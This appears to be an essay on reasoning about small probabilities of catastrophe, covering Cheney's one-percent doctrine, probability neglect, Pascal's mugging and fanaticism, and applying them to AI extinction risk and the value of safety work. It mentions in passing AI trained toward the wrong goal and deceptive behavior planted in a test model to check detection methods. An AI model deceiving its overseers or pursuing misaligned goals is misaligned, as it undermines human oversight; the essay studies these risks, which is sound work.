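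The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion using deaths alone. At $15 million per life, the $72 billion that the government spent in 2016 would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year, while Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year since September 11. Supporters can reply that so few people died because the security measures worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were also few plots in the first months after September 11, before the new measures had much effect.

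Some of the spending passes the test. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming this removes 90% of the risk, it breaks even if it prevents about six attacks like Boston's each year, or one on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find this plausible. They judge that air marshals and full-body airport scanners, which together cost nearly as much, reduce the risk by a negligible amount. Cheney's rule gives no way to distinguish the FBI's work from the scanners, because almost any measure looks worthwhile when catastrophe is treated as certain.

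Precautions can also kill people. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading travelers to drive instead of fly. That is more than the 200 to 300 people a year whom Muslim extremists killed worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after September 11.

### Why people neglect probability

Cheney was unusual in stating his rule openly, but many people behave as if they followed it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of something unpleasant.

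| Unpleasant outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 99% multiplied the payment to avoid losing money by 18, but raised the payment to avoid a shock by less than half.

Sunstein's own experiment gives weaker support. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average rose from $71 to $194 among students who read a plain description, and from $133 to $241 among those who read a gruesome one. The gruesome description seemed to make people less sensitive to the probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. With either description, the average payment less than tripled when the risk rose tenfold.

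The same neglect can lead people to dismiss a danger. In one study, 90% of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they wouldn't wear a seat belt.

Human extinction is about as frightening as any outcome, so Sunstein's evidence suggests that a person could be equally alarmed by a 10% chance and a 0.01% chance. They would then support the same measures at both, although a measure that is clearly worthwhile at 10% can be very wasteful at 0.01%. Someone who hears "0%" and dismisses the risk without listening further is also neglecting probability.

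### Cheney's rule applied to AI

In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant credited both Batman and Cheney with the principle that even a 1% chance of AI destroying humanity should be treated as an absolute certainty, and thought this chance was enough to justify dropping everything else in one's life to help. A second participant objected that people should work on other threats to humanity instead if those were more likely. A third guessed that working on AI risk becomes about as good as supporting the best global-health charities when the chance of doom is about 1 in 10,000. Only the first was following Cheney, since the other two were comparing AI with other uses of the same effort.

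Most public appeals to small probabilities are more modest. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American policymaker who thought nobody should ignore the danger, because things with a 1 in 1,000 chance do sometimes happen. That is a reason to look into the danger, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on it. Chappell argues that a 1% chance of superintelligence warrants investigation and precautions. Price lowers the bar for taking a risk seriously without asking anyone to treat it as certain.

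### What restricting AI could cost

Sunstein calls the dangers that a precaution creates or worsens "substitute risks". The London Review of Books gives two of his examples. A long approval process may keep a harmful drug off the market, but people with the disease keep dying while they wait for a good one. Strict limits on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage but also leave people hungry.

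Delaying AI could lead to deaths, as delaying a drug can. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually lead to medical advances that prevent 1% of those deaths, and a one-year pause would delay those advances by a year. The pause would then lead to about 620,000 deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0075 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused.

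| Chance of extinction without the pause | Share of it that the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.75% |
| 0.01% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | More than all of it |

The 1% is only an assumption. If AI could prevent 10% of deaths, every share would be ten times higher, and no pause could pass the test at a 0.01% risk. Counting years of life instead of lives would strengthen the case for a pause, because medicine mostly saves older people, while extinction would also kill the young. Still, a pause can look obviously prudent to someone who puts the risk at 10% and deadly to someone who puts it at 0.01%, even if both care only about saving lives.

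Restrictions could also concentrate power. A government that limits who may build advanced AI must monitor computing power and choose which companies to license, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing would leave the market to a few firms. Suppose licensing halves the risk of extinction but creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting dictatorship, which counts as half as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction without licensing is 0.01%, the benefit and harm cancel. If it is 1%, the benefit is a hundred times the harm.

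Cheney's rule would require licensing AI at once if applied to a 1% chance of extinction, but would forbid it if applied to a 1% chance of dictatorship from licensing. Sunstein makes this objection to strong precautionary principles in general, since every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of disaster.

Waldron complains that Sunstein gives too little attention to who bears each burden, and that matters here too. Patients would suffer much of the harm from a delay, while developers and their shareholders would collect much of the profit from going faster. Everyone would share the risk of extinction, including people who never agreed to it. A restriction whose total benefits only equal its total harms could therefore be justified because it stops some people from endangering others for profit.

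### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying the loss by its real probability avoids Cheney's mistake, but it can also lead to absurd conclusions. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, described a hypothetical stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue between the stranger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it wise to believe in God.

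In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is therefore 100 days, which is more than the one day Pascal's money is worth to him, so he hands over the wallet.

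Being more skeptical doesn't help Pascal. For any probability *p* above zero, the mugger only has to promise more than 1/*p* days. If Pascal lowers his estimate to 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger can offer 10³² days.

Pascal would be safe from the mugger if his estimate of the probability fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, but common ways of assigning probabilities don't guarantee that. One method halves the probability of a claim for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, so a claim that takes 1,000 bits starts at about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But the mugger needs only a few characters to write 10 to the power of 10 billion, so he can raise the stakes much faster than the method lowers the probability.

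The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to close this gap. Very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the chance that you are one of them should fall roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, which cancels the growth in the stakes. But if Pascal followed this rule strictly, he might have to refuse even after the mugger tore open the sky and showed him the machinery, because he would need an enormous amount of evidence to believe that he could affect that many people.

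### Bounded value, ignored probabilities and fanaticism

Pascal could also put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. Suppose someone values saving *n* lives at *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving any number of people is then worth at most a millionth of one life, or $9 at $9 million per statistical life. This person would give Yudkowsky's mugger the five dollars, but no more than $9. If they thought the threat a hundred times less likely, they would pay no more than 9 cents.

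This answer leads to excessive caution when a great deal is already secure. The same person would choose to save a trillion people for certain over a 99% chance of saving a trillion trillion. The value of helping someone can also depend on how many people have already done well, even in a distant galaxy or in ancient Egypt, because their lives bring the total value closer to the limit.

Other philosophers would ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for a coin-tossing game with infinite expected winnings that no sensible person would pay much to play. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, which such men don't worry about. Nicholas Smith defended the approach in 2014, arguing that no practical activity requires infinite precision. Bradley Monton, who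 named it Nicolausian discounting in 2019, argues that people who always maximize expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death.

However, small risks add up. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every day has a 17% chance of dying from it within ten years. Whether a danger falls below the threshold can also depend on how people divide it into scenarios. If AI could cause extinction in a hundred different ways, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, Buffon would ignore every one of them, even though the total risk is about 0.5%. A defender of the threshold can reply that people should add the scenarios together before applying it, but then needs a rule for which scenarios belong together.

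Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good can be better than a modest good for certain, a conclusion most people try to avoid. He doesn't find this attractive, but thinks rejecting it is worse. People who reject it have to turn down trades that look obviously good, or let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect. They may also have to choose an option knowing they would prefer the other if they learned more.

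Accepting fanaticism means that Pascal should probably pay unless he has some other reason to refuse. A donor who could certainly save a thousand children would have to compare that with a strange project that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁰ happy lives, and the project's expected value is far higher, at 10 billion lives. The possibility that the project might do equal harm would remove this advantage only if the two chances cancelled almost perfectly, because with 10⁴⁰ lives at stake, even a tiny difference between them would decide the comparison.

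### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory has an unwelcome consequence of this kind. In their story, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. That seems well worth the risk, but he then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% reduction in the chance of success, and keeps making similar offers.

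| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 sextillion |

Anyone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that recommends this *reckless*. Anyone who stops must at some point refuse a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call *timid*. A person could instead insist that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last isn't better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone with such preferences could pay a small fee at each exchange and end up with the ticket they started with.

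Each option looks unacceptable, and philosophers haven't agreed on which is least bad. People making decisions about AI don't need to wait for them to agree, as long as the argument for safety work doesn't depend on the cases in the table where the options give different answers.

### Whether the AI argument is a mugging

The science writer Tom Chivers expressed a common suspicion in a 2021 interview listed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). He considered AI a plausible existential risk, but said that it "feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging". Whether the comparison fits depends on the probability of catastrophe and on whose lives he was counting. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical 100 trillion future people.

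| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected lives lost, counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 100 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100 |

A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 83 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for serious preparation. At that probability, the argument is not a Pascal's mugging. It uses the actual world population rather than an invented astronomical figure, and 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. A limit on how much value an outcome can have would hardly change the conclusion unless the limit were very low. Most well-known public estimates are higher than 1%. Axios gives Elon Musk's as about 20% and Amodei's as 10% to 25%.

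If the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, protecting the people now alive would justify spending about $75,000 at most, even if the protection were complete. Adding 100 trillion future people raises the limit to $900 million, and adding 10⁴⁰ raises it beyond what the world could pay. The three calculations use the same probability and differ only in the number of imagined future people. Someone who asks for large sums on that basis is making the mugger's argument, whether or not they are sincere.

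A one-in-a-million risk is harder to classify. Counting only people now alive, complete protection would be worth about $75 billion, so a cheap and effective program could be worth buying without any appeal to the far future. Buffon would still ignore the risk. It is useful to check whether a program is worth its cost without counting future generations. Future people may matter just as much, but an argument that fails without them depends on a disputed answer to Pascal's mugging.

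Yudkowsky rejects the Pascalian argument for AI safety. In a 2013 essay, he wrote that people concerned about human extinction shouldn't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts, because some other danger should have equally large stakes and a much better chance of mattering. He thinks AI deserves attention because he considers catastrophe likely.

### Is 1% a natural minimum?

Some people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% only because they are reluctant to go lower. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes this reluctance, arguing that smaller past disasters don't imply even a 1% chance of an unprecedented one orders of magnitude larger. In large systems, probabilities are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins, less than one in a trillion. The essay adds that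 earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

The essay is right that nobody is obliged to put every conceivable disaster at 1%. But in its coin example, the chance of 40 heads is one in a trillion only if the coins are fair and independent. If there is a 1% chance that all of them have heads on both sides, the chance of 40 heads is just over 1%. The equivalent for AI is a single mistaken assumption that makes many safeguards fail together. The history of earlier revolutions is some evidence against such a failure, though none produced machines that could do research.

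A commenter on the essay described a better way to reach a low estimate. They imagined several specific disasters, such as a powerful agent trained toward the wrong goal or a person deliberately building a destructive system, gave each a small probability and added them up. They then wondered whether those small numbers reflected evidence or only a reluctance to write zero. Anyone who uses a low estimate to justify preparation needs to ask the same question.

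### One vote among millions

Even if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, one person's chance of preventing it is tiny. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety would together lower the risk from 5% to 4%. On average, each person would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Almost all of them could have skipped the work without changing whether humanity survives, which makes the work look like a Pascal's mugging for each of them.

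Defenders of such work compare it to voting, which few people consider a case of Pascal's mugging. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $1,000 better off, the total benefit is $330 billion, and one vote is worth an expected $5,500 to the country. By the same reasoning, the average safety worker in the example saves an expected 8,300 lives.

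Some critics think the chance that one AI safety worker prevents a catastrophe is so small that acting on it amounts to Pascal's mugging. Philosophers such as Jason Brennan have pointed out that, under a simple model, one vote almost never matters either. If 100 million people vote and each has a 50.5% chance of choosing one candidate, the probability of a tie is a decimal point followed by more than 2,000 zeros. But this assumes we know the 50.5% exactly. If the true figure could equally be anything from 45% to 55%, the probability of a tie is about 1 in 10 million. Safety workers are similarly unsure how much work is enough, so each has some chance of making the difference.

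The comparison also shows why a shared effort differs from a mugging. If all 10,000 safety workers stay at home because their individual chances are negligible, the risk rises by one percentage point. The chance that Bostrom's mugger has magic powers stays at 1 in 10 quadrillion even if 10,000 people give him their wallets. Buffon's threshold is sensible for the wallets, but it gives a disastrous answer for the workers unless he applies it to the group's effect instead of each person's.

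Voting is much better understood than safety research, however. Votes count toward the result, but a research project may contribute nothing, or may fail for the same reason as all the others. It may even do harm, as Marcus believes the warnings about AI have done by attracting investors. Voters face a milder version of this problem. If a voter has only a 51% chance of picking the better candidate, the value of their vote falls from $5,500 to $110, because the expected harm cancels most of the expected benefit. The same doubt about whether safety work helps or harms would reduce 8,300 expected lives to 166.

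The difficulty grows for someone who puts the risk near zero. If the 10,000 workers could remove a fifth of a 0.01% risk, each would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 500 million and save about 17 expected lives. That would still be a worthwhile career, but nobody could distinguish an effect that small from no effect, or from slight harm. Evidence that the work helps would have to come from what the group can measure, such as whether its methods catch deceptive behavior that researchers planted in a test model.
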